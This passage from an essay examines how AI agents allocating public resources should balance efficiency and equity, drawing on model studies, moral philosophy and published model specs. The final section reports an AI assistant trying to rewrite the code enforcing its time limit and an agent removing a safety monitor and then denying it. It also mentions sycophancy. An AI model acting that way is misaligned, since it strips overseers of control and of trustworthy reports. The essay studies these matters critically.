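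The decision-maker was a committee in about 60% of the cases and a medical team or an individual, such as a patient or doctor, in the rest. The choice of principle varied much more with who was deciding than with which model was answering. Among three GPT models, the odds of choosing the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team was. The odds of choosing the patient's benefit were 4.2 and 3.5 times as high, respectively.

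The researchers call this an authority bias, but committees and individuals faced different cases, rather than the same case with only the decision-maker changed. The counts for the three models imply that a committee was deciding in 108 of the cases involving justice, a medical team in nine and an individual in only two. The patient's wishes therefore usually conflicted with justice, the principle the models favored most, when a committee was deciding, and with a principle they favored less in the other cases.

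That alone could produce a large effect. If models followed the patient's wishes in 35% of cases against justice and in 75% against the other principles, the odds would differ by a factor of 5.6, even if who was deciding had no effect on the models' choices. The true effect of the role could be anywhere from zero to most of what the paper reports.

An easy way to test whether the wording affects a model's choices would be to send each case twice, once with "the hospital committee" and once with "the patient's doctor". This matters to public bodies because the files their agents read will often name an agency or a panel. If those words make a model more likely to protect the budget, an official could change who gets treatment by editing a job title.

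### A thousand lead tests

Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, gave models a task closer to the work a public agent might do. They asked five configurations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to distribute 1,000 blood lead tests for children among Chicago's neighbourhoods, and then did the same for New York and Washington, D.C. The models had to find the evidence themselves, and most ran in modes designed for long research tasks.

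The prompt named four criteria without weighting them: the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of high test results, and the share of residents with public health coverage. The researchers compared each configuration's top three neighbourhoods in each city with their own list of the three most at risk, and scored it by the share of these nine it included. The best, ChatGPT 5 in its deep research mode, included six, and Gemini 2.5 Flash included two. The average score was 0.46. No configuration put West Englewood, one of Chicago's areas with the most lead poisoning, in its top three.

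Afane and colleagues blame the models' errors on outdated data and on articles that described neighbourhoods as vulnerable without evidence. They also report that the models' write-ups often looked detailed and well supported even when the conclusions were wrong, so a busy official would have had little reason to doubt them.

Some of these errors may be different judgments about who should come first, which the prompt left open. In Washington, Gemini sent 505 of the 1,000 tests to ZIP codes 20032 and 20019. Both have below-average rates of high lead results, but more than 40% of their residents rely on public coverage, which the prompt described as a strong indicator of vulnerability. A model that gave coverage a lot of weight would choose them. The researchers' score gives the lead rate a fixed weight of 0.5, but the models never saw that weight. The researchers' list favours need for this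 particular test, while Gemini's choice looks more like giving priority to people who are worse off in general.

This defence is weaker for the two configurations that left ZIP code 20011 out of their top three, even though it had almost twice the lead rate of any other area and many untested children. Only an unusual set of weights would justify that. The study did not give the models the correct data and ask again, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from bad research and how much from different priorities.

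The score also doesn't measure how many tests each place gets. In New York, ChatGPT 5 gave its top three neighbourhoods 425 tests in one mode and 110 in another, using the same prompt. The first plan concentrates tests in the places the model rated most at risk, while the second spreads them widely. A health department would probably want to debate which approach to take, but here the choice of mode decided it.

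### Are models more egalitarian about health?

The lotteries and the preference for justice suggest that models lean towards equality in medicine, but Shi and colleagues concluded from their mayor simulation that most models lean strongly towards efficiency. The studies measured different things, so the difference in their findings may have little to do with whether the subject was medicine.

In the kidney cases about blame, both patients would do equally well, so a lottery sacrificed no efficiency. If one patient stood to gain 20 years and the other 10, a fair coin would lose five years on average compared with choosing the first patient, and a model that still chose the coin would show a real preference for equal chances. The mayor faced that kind of trade-off in every round. When Dickerson and colleagues gave their patients different life expectancies, the models put more weight on the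 years gained than people did. That result is closer to what the mayor simulation suggested than to the idea that models are egalitarian by default in medicine.

The studies also defined fairness differently. It meant an equal number of tasks for each resident in the mayor study, an equal chance for each patient in the kidney study, and often a limit on spending per patient in the rare-disease cases. Also, a single choice between two patients cannot reveal inequality that builds up over time. If Dickerson and colleagues had calculated a Gini coefficient across repeated choices, the decisions of models that always chose the lighter drinker might have looked as unequal as the mayors' decisions.

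The mayors' instructions and the feedback they received could have pushed them further toward concentrating the work. The instructions named efficiency, and the mayors saw a running record of returns but only the three most recent rounds of conversation. A resident who had just succeeded was an obvious choice for the next task. The models in the medical studies, by contrast, never learned how a patient fared. Feedback plausibly contributed, but Shi and colleagues did not run the simulation without it, so its effect remains a conjecture.

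Training may be another cause. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that developers' use of human feedback, which penalises answers that could look discriminatory, may strengthen models' preference for equal chances. The effect might be stronger when the choice involves a smoker with kidney disease than when it involves the mayor's residents, who had labels such as "AAA". Nobody has tested this comparison.

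A direct test would keep the numbers from the mayor scenario but replace the 12 workers with 12 patients and the maths problems with treatment sessions. The model would see the same feedback after each round. If it still concentrated the sessions on the patients who gained most, the apparent lean toward equality in medicine would have come from how researchers built the vignettes.

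## Which priority should an agent follow when none has been set?

When an agent handling a public resource has been given no priority, the best-supported approach is to look for a balance between efficiency and equity that somebody accountable has already chosen. A language model's own leanings are not a sound basis for the choice, since it may favour the largest total or equal shares only because of how a prompt was worded. Sometimes nobody has chosen a balance, and then the merits of the rules philosophers have proposed for dividing scarce goods matter. Each of these rules gives the wrong result in some cases.

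### The largest total

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) discusses a drug that six people need to survive. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Derek Parfit defended that choice: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more" (quoted in *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals*). On this view, counting people is a way of treating them equally, because an allocator who ignored the numbers would act as if four of the five were not there.

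Another argument for saving the larger number appeals to self-interest. Suppose 100 islanders buy a rescue ship in case their volcano erupts, but the ship can reach only one end of the island. They expect 80 of them to be at the north end during an eruption and 20 at the south end, but nobody knows who will be where. Each islander has an 80% chance of rescue if the ship always goes to the larger group and a 50% chance if the captain tosses a coin, so everybody has a reason to vote for the first policy.

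Taurek, who thinks that numbers do not matter in themselves, accepts this argument. But it works only while people don't know where they will be. If the same 20 people always live in the south, the policy gives them no chance of rescue, although they paid as much for the ship as everyone else. The villagers in the dial-a-ride example are also in that position, because they know that their trips will always take an hour and that an agent maximizing the number of trips will refuse them every day.

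A defender of the largest total can reply that the villagers may benefit from some other service, such as a subsidised school, and that these things even out. Taurek despairs of finding a clear argument in this reply. It is especially hard for an agent to rely on, because the agent can see the van bookings but not the school budget.

### Priority to the worst off

In the 1990s Parfit described the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person receiving it is. Unlike a concern for equality, it gives no reason to close the gap between town and village by cancelling the town's trips, because no villager gains. The view is intuitive because an hour of van time does more for someone who otherwise cannot leave the village than for someone with a bus stop outside.

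John Rawls went further and gave the worst off strict priority. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his requirement that social and economic inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". Rawls wrote this for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) notes that he agreed strict priority was inappropriate for distributing specific resources. Scholars disagree about which institutions count as basic. A national benefits system might, but a van timetable surely doesn't, so an agent could not cite Rawls to justify a timetable that gives the worst off strict priority.

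The usual objection to strict priority is that it can use up most of a resource on the worst off, as when one remote district absorbed 85 of 100 van-hours and left everybody with very few trips. The priority view avoids this by giving the worst off extra weight instead of an absolute claim. But somebody has to choose the weight, and no argument for the priority view establishes which one is right. A village trip takes as long as three town trips, so the van goes to the town if a village trip counts double, and to the village if it counts four times as much.

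It can also be hard to say who is worst off. Persad and colleagues compare an acutely ill patient who needs a liver today with a healthier one whose liver disease is getting worse. If livers are always scarce, the second patient may end up just as ill with no liver available. They also argue that somebody who would die young is worse off than somebody who would die old, even if the older patient is sicker now. An agent told only to help the worst off would have to decide whether that means the people who are worst off today, those with the worst prospects, or those who have had the worst lives so far.

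### Equal chances

Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five others. He argues that the one would lose as much by dying as any of the five would, and that nobody suffers the five losses added together. A coin toss gives each of the six an even chance, which he thinks best expresses equal concern for them. He would also toss a coin if the choice were between one person and fifty.

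Frances Kamm's objection, also quoted in *Ethical heuristics*, is that an allocator who tosses a coin whatever the numbers acts as if there were one person on each side, so the other four make no difference. A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives the larger group a larger chance. *Don't Count on Taurek* calls this the view that numbers "partly count". In Taurek's case, an ordinary coin toss saves three people on average, a lottery that gives the five a five-in-six chance saves about 4.3, and always choosing the five saves five.

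Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, distinguishes fairness from goodness. He holds that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should still save the five because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Fairness can outweigh the greater good when the numbers are close. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that tossing a coin might be right when choosing between a group of 1,000,000 and one of 1,000,001, because the value of an equal chance could outweigh one extra life.

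Broome also writes, in a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get "none at all". A housing agent that considered only fairness in this sense could leave 12 homes empty, so it needs some other reason to allocate the homes.

Lotteries are more attractive when people's claims are about equal, and public bodies use them. *Lottery or Triage?* reports that Oregon allocated access to Medicaid by lottery, and that an influential article on rationing during the COVID-19 pandemic recommended choosing randomly between patients with similar prospects. A lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England, caused an outcry, but Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, defends lotteries because they keep unjust influences out of the decision. He adds that a deliberate lottery can be better than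 a "natural" one that people suspect of bias.

An agent is most likely to default to order of arrival as its natural lottery, because applications usually carry a date. Persad and colleagues reject this method, despite its apparent neutrality, because it favours people who hear about a service early, travel quickly and don't have to fit queuing around a job or children. A random draw among applicants with similar claims removes that advantage, and an agent can run one in a second.

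### Several principles at once

Persad and colleagues examine eight simple principles for allocating scarce treatment and conclude that none is enough alone. They reject first come, first served and sickest first. Their proposal, the complete lives system, combines five of the others: youngest first, saving the most lives, best prognosis, a lottery between roughly equal candidates and, in a public health emergency, priority for people whose work saves others. They modify "youngest first" to give people between about 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment, arguing that adolescents have received an upbringing and formed plans, while infants have not.

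The case for combining principles is that each one includes something that matters and leaves out something else that matters. A lottery treats people equally, but it might select someone who would gain four months of life over someone who would gain 40 years.

Critics call the system ageist. Persad and colleagues reply that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a rule that favours the young treats people equally over their whole lives, unlike a rule that favours one race or sex. That reply is fair if the rule has been in force for decades, but it is less convincing for someone who is already 65 when the rule begins and was never favoured when young.

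A more serious difficulty for an agent is that the system doesn't assign weights to its principles. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. Saving the most lives favours the three 70-year-olds, while youth and total years gained (60 against 30) favour the 20-year-old. They call their system a framework, not an algorithm, which suits a committee that can debate the case, but an agent instructed to follow it would have to invent the weights.

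Combined principles do not win general agreement either. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey in Jordan, 48.5% of respondents chose "sickest first", which Persad and colleagues reject, as the most important principle for allocating donated organs. Only 22.7% chose a combination of principles, and 2.4% chose priority for the young. An agent that imposed the complete lives system on a hospital there would overrule most of the people it served, though a survey cannot refute the moral argument for that system.

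### A weight that changes with scarcity

How much weight the worst off should get may also depend on how bad conditions are. Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times and those most likely to survive first in a disaster. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, designed a welfare function that makes this switch automatically.

Echenique and colleagues model ventilator allocation with two kinds of patient. In their numerical example, a frail patient has a 10% chance of surviving without a ventilator and a stronger one has a 50% chance. A ventilator doubles either figure, adding 10 percentage points for a frail patient and 50 for a stronger one. The efficient policy treats stronger patients first and gives any leftover ventilators to frail ones. The fair policy does the opposite. Echenique and colleagues prove that no other policy can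 beat both of these, so the planner only has to compare the two.

The planner scores each policy by mixing two numbers, the average chance of survival and the lowest chance that any patient has. The lowest chance counts for more when the score itself is high. In the simplest version, the weight on it equals the score:

score = (1 − score) × average + score × lowest

The score appears on both sides because it depends on the weight and also sets it. Solving the equation gives

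score = average ÷ (1 + average − lowest)

With 100 patients and 50 ventilators, the results are:

| Frail patients | Policy | Expected survivors | Lowest chance of survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Efficient | 71 | 10% | 0.441 |
| 10 | Fair | 67 | 20% | 0.456 |
| 30 | Efficient | 63 | 10% | 0.412 |
| 30 | Fair | 51 | 20% | 0.389 |

When 10 patients are frail, treating them first saves four fewer lives on average but doubles the lowest chance of survival, and the fair policy scores higher. When 30 are frail, the same improvement means saving 12 fewer lives, and the efficient policy scores higher. The switch comes when frail patients make up 18.75% of the total, or 15% with only 20 ventilators. Echenique and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for any supply of ventilators and rises as the supply grows.

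By this standard, an agent that always defaulted to "frail patients first" or "most survivors" would be wrong on one side of the threshold. A fixed formula need not be. If the weight on the lowest chance stayed at 0.4 whatever the score, the fair policy would still win with 10 frail patients and the efficient one with 30, because helping every frail patient reduces efficiency more as their number grows. But the switch would come at about 17 frail patients whether there were 20 ventilators or 70. With the changing weight, it depends on supply, coming at 15 frail patients with 20 ventilators and about 21 with 70.

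The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the score measures fairness only by the lowest chance of survival. If there are 20 ventilators and 21 frail patients, treating 20 of them leaves the lowest chance at 10%, so the model records no gain in fairness and gives every ventilator to stronger patients. On the priority view, helping those 20 very ill people would count for a lot. Another assumption is that a ventilator multiplies everybody's chance by the same factor, so stronger patients gain more. If it instead added 40 percentage points to each patient's chance, treating frail patients first would save just as many lives, and there would be no trade-off.

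The direction of the switch is also an assumption. Echenique and colleagues assume that a society that prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one will still prefer the unequal one when everybody's benefit shrinks in the same proportion. They also work out the opposite assumption, under which the worst off get more priority as things get worse, and give examples from schools. When Indonesia's economy shrank by more than 13% during the Asian financial crisis that began in 1997, the government sent scholarships to the poorest students. In 2021 a US law barred states from cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere in the district. After the 2008 recession, American school cuts had fallen more heavily on poorer students. So an agent that knows only that a resource has become scarcer cannot tell whether to give the worst off more priority or less.

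The paper also describes how a simple emergency clause can be impossible to follow. Suppose a frail patient and a stronger patient need the same ventilator, and the agent is instructed to maximise average survival while welfare is below 40%, and otherwise to help the worst off. If the agent treats the stronger patient, average survival is 55%, which is too high for the emergency rule to apply. If it treats the frail patient, welfare under the normal rule is that patient's 20% chance of survival, which is too low for the normal rule to apply. Neither choice is consistent with the instructions. An authority could avoid this by tying the emergency rule to something the agent's choice does not change, such as the number of ventilators in stock, but it would have to justify the threshold it picked.

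### Law and established practice

If philosophy cannot settle how much weight to give efficiency and equity, an agent could use the weights of the institution where it works. The best reason to do so is that an institution's own principles for allocating scarce goods, which Elster calls principles of local justice, often reflect facts about the service that a general theory leaves out. People also plan around these principles. Someone who has waited six years for a kidney under a rule that gives priority to waiting time has a fair complaint if an agent starts giving priority to younger patients instead.

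However, existing practice can be unjust. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle decided who would get scarce dialysis machines partly by judging patients' social worth, and critics attacked the policy for favouring parents and churchgoers. An agent that had learned that practice would have ranked patients the same way.

Keeping an existing practice is also a choice about who gets what, as it was when Boston kept its old school timetable. If the dial-a-ride service has always refused to serve the villages, an agent that copies last month's schedule refuses them again. The villagers lose as much as they would if the agent had designed the schedule itself.

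These objections show that a practice doesn't have authority just because it is old. Its authority depends on whether anybody chose it, whether the law allows it and whether the people it disadvantages can challenge it. A schedule that a transit board voted for in public has more authority than one that exists because the old software happened to count trips. The objections don't show that the agent should use its own judgement instead, since that could be unjust too.

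### What a fair procedure would accept

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin made a similar test the centre of their theory of health-care rationing in the late 1990s. They doubted that people would ever agree on principles precise enough to settle real cases, so they asked what would make a decision acceptable to those who lose by it. They proposed four conditions. The decision-makers must publish their reasons. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant. There must be a way to appeal the decision and revise it in light of new arguments. And someone must make sure that these three conditions are met.

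A fair procedure is attractive because people who disagree about who should get a kidney can still agree on how to decide. Persad and colleagues accept that allocation needs a procedure the public can understand and revise, but they say this is not enough, because a fair procedure can still produce an unjust result. For example, a council could publish its reasons, hear appeals and still give recent arrivals almost no chance of a home. Under Daniels and Sabin's conditions, those people could at least see the reasons for the decision and challenge them.

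An agent told to follow whatever a fair procedure would accept also has to guess when no procedure has taken place. Even a good guess would not satisfy the four conditions, because nobody has published reasons or heard an appeal, and a villager who objects has no decision-maker to address. The agent would be presenting a choice it made alone as one the public had agreed to.

### Choosing without knowing your own place

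Rawls imagined a fair procedure in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what position they will occupy, so they cannot favour themselves. He predicted that they would put the worst off first. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose the largest total, which is also what Taurek's islanders have reason to do.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were computer-controlled, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, by helping players with dense fields, or collect trees for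 the most disadvantaged players. Some chose before they knew which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

The veil made people more likely to choose to help the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the first, with 239 participants, it multiplied the odds by 9.3, but the plausible range was wide, from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies, with about 890 participants each, gave more precise estimates of 2.6 and 2.2. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 means that if half the people who know their position choose to help the disadvantaged, about 72% would do so behind the veil.

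Participants then learned that they might have a new field and said which principle they would now choose. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it, 66% kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had made it without it. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen the largest total and now stood to lose by it. Of these, 29% kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 33% if they had made it without it.

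Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect to thoughts about fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. But people gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices made on other grounds. Two further results complicate this explanation. The veil still had an effect when participants knew that the other players were bots, which have no claim to fair treatment. And it had no clear effect when the principles were labelled only "A" and "B", with a chart of the outcomes. That study had only 235 participants and could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" contributed to the veil's effect.

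This is evidence against the idea that people behind a veil of ignorance will simply choose the largest total. It does not show how much of the total they would give up, because participants could choose between only two principles, and earlier experiments by other researchers had found support for mixtures that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. The participants in the main studies also all lived in the UK and could earn at most £1.50 each from the harvest.

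The experiments cannot make a principle legitimate. No transit authority authorized the participants to decide how to allocate its buses, and the people who would lose a service under their preferred principle had no say in the choice and no way to appeal it. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of this kind cannot conclusively settle a normative question. They say in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) that how to run a fair and inclusive process for choosing an AI system's values is "still left open".

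### The right distribution, or somebody's decision?

Much of the disagreement over these rules is about whether the agent's job is to work out the right distribution and produce it, or to act within a balance that someone accountable has chosen, even if the agent could think of a better one.

There are good reasons for the first view. Missing dialysis harms a villager just as much when a board voted for the timetable. People rightly blame officials who carry out cruel rules and say that the decision was not theirs. Boards also avoid hard votes, and somebody has to send out the vans in the meantime. If an agent could reliably recognize what justice required, it would be strange to tell it to ignore that.

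Taurek's essay contains the best answer. He thinks that the private owner of a drug may give it to a friend, but that the captain of a coastguard ship may not rescue friends first. The ship belongs to the public and each person in danger has an equal claim on it, so the captain owes them all a justification and must follow a policy "agreeable to those whose resource it is". An agent that schedules public vans is in the captain's position. Even if its own idea of a fair timetable were excellent, it would have no right to impose that idea on people who pay for the vans and had no part in choosing the timetable.

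There are practical reasons as well. Thoughtful people have disagreed for half a century about whether to save one person or five, so an agent's confidence that it has found the right distribution should not reassure anyone. Priorities also differed between the models tested so far and varied with the answer format. And if hundreds of agencies used the same model, they would all make its mistakes, whereas a bad local rule affects only one area and someone is accountable for it.

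For public resources, then, the second view seems stronger. It still allows an agent to refuse to carry out an existing practice. An agent in 1960s Seattle could have declined to score patients for churchgoing and told the committee why. Quietly replacing the committee's ranking with its own would have been different, because it would have moved patients down the list without anyone giving them the justification they were owed.

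The second view gives no answer when no accountable person has chosen a priority and there is no time to find someone who can. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, staff at a flooded New Orleans hospital had to improvise an order of evacuation. They began with patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last. Echenique and colleagues cite this as a switch to saving the most lives. An agent could face a much smaller version of this problem if the vans leave at eight and nobody answers the phone. It would then have to use one of the rules above, and some uses are easier to defend than others. Drawing lots between passengers with similar needs requires no view about whose life matters more. Keeping a few village trips in the schedule avoids shutting out the same people every day. If the agent uses such a rule for one morning and tells the manager what it did, the manager can still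 choose a different balance for the next.

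## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent whose instructions include no priority can use its own rule for a morning or hold the vans until the manager replies. Asking is worthwhile when the agent expects to lose more by guessing wrongly than by waiting.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the authority that divides 100 van-hours a week between compact district A and spread-out district B uses an agent, which has narrowed the principal's wishes to two possibilities: the most trips in total, or the best result for whichever district is worse served. The agent can score each division of the hours under each aim, as a share of the best possible result. Equal hours provide 700 trips in total, out of a possible 1,000. They provide 200 trips in B, the worse-served district, when the most that the worse-served district can get is 286. Equal hours therefore score 0.70 under both aims.

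| Division | Score if the aim is the most trips | Score if the aim is the worse-served district | Average at even odds | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hours to A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Equal hours | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Equal trips | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

If the two aims are equally likely, equal trips is the best guess, with an expected score of 0.79. An agent that asks and gets a clear answer can score 1.00 under either aim, so asking can raise the expected score by up to 0.21, about a fifth of the best possible weekly score.

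The value of an answer depends on how sure the agent already is. An agent that is 90% sure the principal wants the most trips would give every hour to A and expect a score of 0.90, so an answer would add only 0.10. An answer is worth the most, 0.30, when the agent is 70% sure, because all three divisions of the hours then have an expected score of 0.70.

The value of asking also depends on whether the person who answers knows the authority's real aim. If the manager reports that aim correctly only four times in five, the agent should still follow the answer, but at even odds the answer is worth 0.07 instead of 0.21. The agent may therefore be justified in waiting longer for a written policy from the board than for a reply from somebody who is also guessing.

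How much service passengers lose while the agent waits depends on whether the vans keep running. If the vans stand idle, each day of waiting loses a seventh of the week's service, or 0.14, so at even odds the agent should wait one day for a clear answer but not two. If the vans run on the agent's best guess until the manager replies, passengers lose no service, and an answer that arrives after two days still improves the other five, which is worth 0.15. So when a guess is easy to change, the agent can usually act and ask at the same time.

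### When the odds are unknown

If the agent has no sensible way to estimate what the principal wants, it can choose the division whose worst possible loss is smallest, a rule decision theorists call minimax regret. Here that means equal hours, which lose 0.30 whichever aim is right. Moving an hour to either district would increase the loss under one of the aims.

This rule is cautious, but an agent following it doesn't use evidence about what the principal wants. Even with good reason to be 95% sure that the principal wants the most trips, the agent would split the hours equally, for an expected score of 0.70 when 0.95 was possible. The rule also protects only against the aims the agent has thought of. Suppose again that one trip in ten in A and three in four in B are medical, and that the principal cares only about medical trips. Equal hours would then provide 200 of a possible 300 medical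 trips, a loss of 0.33.

Both methods also depend on a value judgement about how to put two aims on one scale. Scoring each aim as a share of its own maximum treats losing all 286 trips in the worse-served district as being as bad as losing all 1,000 trips in total. An agent could instead count every lost trip as equally bad under either aim. At even odds, giving both districts equal trips would then lose 214 trips on average, while giving everything to A would lose only 143, so the best guess would be to leave B without a van. The division with the smallest worst loss would also change to about 71 hours for A and 29 for B. Neither scale is correct, and an agent that reports "an expected score of 0.79" without mentioning the scale hides part of the choice it was supposed to raise.

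### What the sum leaves out

The vans can go somewhere else tomorrow, but many allocations are permanent. If a housing agent lets 12 homes to the wrong applicants, the tenants will have moved in before anyone corrects the rule, and a late answer can't change who gets those homes. The score also doesn't account for serious harm to one person. It counts a missed dialysis session as one lost trip, which another trip the next week would offset.

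Asking is more valuable when a decision repeats, because one answer can settle many cases. Suppose the delay and staff time needed to ask a question are equivalent to losing 0.3 of a week's service. At even odds, asking isn't worthwhile for a timetable that lasts one week, but it is for one that lasts two, when the answer is worth 0.43 of a week's service. If an agent misreads who should come first and handles 5,000 benefit claims that way, the errors don't average out, because the same kind of applicant loses every time.

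But asking takes time, and the officials who answer are rarely the people who have to wait. A household entitled to a food-assistance decision within seven days can't spend five of them waiting for an official to settle a point of policy. A developer who penalised an agent's errors but ignored its delays would train it to ask about everything.

Officials also run out of attention. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) write in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* that, for ordinary users, an assistant risks serious mistakes if it seeks too little information and loses the convenience people wanted from it if it seeks too much. In a public office, asking too much can also lead to mistakes, because officials may stop considering each question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a guide to how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions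 may get them into the habit of confirming everything. If a manager considers half of the agent's questions and approves the rest without considering them, the average value of asking at even odds falls from 0.21 to about 0.11, though the records will still show that a human approved every choice.

The remedy is for the agent to ask about rules instead of individual cases. Forty applications in a day might all raise the question of whether a household with children should go ahead of one that has waited longer. It is easier for an official to think that question through and answer it once than to answer it forty times.

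### Going ahead, for now or for good

An agent can go ahead without asking if every plausible aim leads to the same choice, or if the principal has already settled the matter somewhere the agent can read. It should check those records first, since asking a board a question already settled in its minutes wastes the board's attention.

An agent can go ahead provisionally if a wrong guess about the principal's aim would do little harm, somebody can reverse the decision, and the principal will hear about it before the agent has repeated it many times. The agent should then prefer an option that is tolerable under every likely aim, and give it an end date so that a stopgap doesn't become the policy because nobody replied.

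An agent should stop and ask when a wrong guess could do lasting harm or would set a rule for many people, provided that waiting does less damage than the guess might. When two patients need the same ventilator tonight, waiting until morning is also irreversible, so stopping is no safer than choosing. The hospital has to decide how to choose between such patients before the agent starts work.

| Task | What the agent should do | Why |
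|---|---|---|
| Use idle van-hours to add trips in both districts | Go ahead | Both aims favour it |
| Schedule tomorrow's vans when nobody answers the phone | Go ahead provisionally and keep asking | The manager can change the next day's schedule |
| Set the timetable for a year | Draft it, then stop | The same people would lose every week, and there is time to ask |
| Let 12 homes under an unclear rule | Stop | Nobody can easily undo a tenancy |
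| Close a benefit case over a missing document | Stop | A family could lose money for food, and a caseworker can check |

An agent should pause only the disputed decision. While waiting for an answer about next year's timetable, it can keep running the current one. But the current timetable also favours somebody, so the question needs a deadline and a second person to ask if the first does not reply.

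### What developers tell their models

Companies that build language models publish guidance on what models should do when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it wants models to use good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", which include specification gaps.

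Under the new edition, a model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action would be costly, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a further passage, which warns against a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. The model may point out consequences the person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as a choice they have made. Under that guidance, the van agent should tell the manager that maximising trips leaves the villages with nothing, rather than conclude that any decent manager would object and quietly change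 the schedule.

An earlier edition, from October 2025, comes closer to the calculation above. OpenAI told agents to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding when a user's goals or values were unclear. If uncertainty remained, the agent was to make reasonable assumptions acceptable across the plausible scenarios, which is much the same idea as choosing equal hours. Agent and user were also supposed to agree beforehand on a "scope of autonomy" that covered which tasks the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, how to trade them off and when to pause. The scope would expire after a set time.

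A transit authority could use that list almost unchanged, but it should write its own version into the agent's instructions. The October 2025 edition included control of side effects among the rules that users could not override. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition makes it a principle that users can explicitly override, though the practical effect may be small because users could already authorise many side effects.

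Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. For an agency, the two approaches differ partly in predictability. Officials can check an agent against a written rule about when to pause. A model that relies on its character may handle an unforeseen case better, but it is harder to predict when it will ask. Constantin (2026) mentions in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and instructs models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

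None of these instructions about when to pause or ask covers how to weigh one passenger against another. OpenAI's examples include a business trip, unread newsletters and a changed bank account, where the person who answers the question would also suffer most of the harm from a mistake. With public vans, the manager answers, but a mistake harms the villagers. The value of care comes closest because it includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, but an agent can do this for both districts and still not know how to divide 100 hours.

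OpenAI also rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", a red line that Mowshowitz says has not changed. An agent could hardly rely on this rule to refuse a ridership network, even though a timetable that leaves out every village does exclude people at scale. The phrase appears beside manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, and a board may lawfully choose such a network.

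There is a respectable reason for leaving the weights out. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Few people would want a software company to set the priority between town and village for every council that uses its model. So a public body that has failed to set a priority can't expect the developer's guidance to supply one.

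An agent that asks its user, the manager, learns what the manager wants, but it may still need to ask whether the manager or the board has the authority to decide.

### Do agents ask?

OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, compared 16 models with their developers' published specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It also describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own guidance. These findings concern behaviour in general and do not measure how often an agent notices that nobody has told it whom to prioritise.

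The allocation experiments offer only hints about when models ask, because most of their prompts required an answer. In the kidney study, models could answer "I need more information" when the researchers offered that option, but they seldom did. When GPT-4 declined to choose between homeless households, researchers repeated the prompt until it answered. An agency's software could easily do the same by treating a question as a failed run and trying again.

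Agents working on longer tasks have sometimes removed an obstacle without asking. Gabriel and colleagues describe an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite the code imposing its strict time limit. Acting provisionally also depends on the agent accurately reporting what it did, which isn't guaranteed. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, according to Constantin, an agent got rid of a monitor meant to keep it safe and later denied it.

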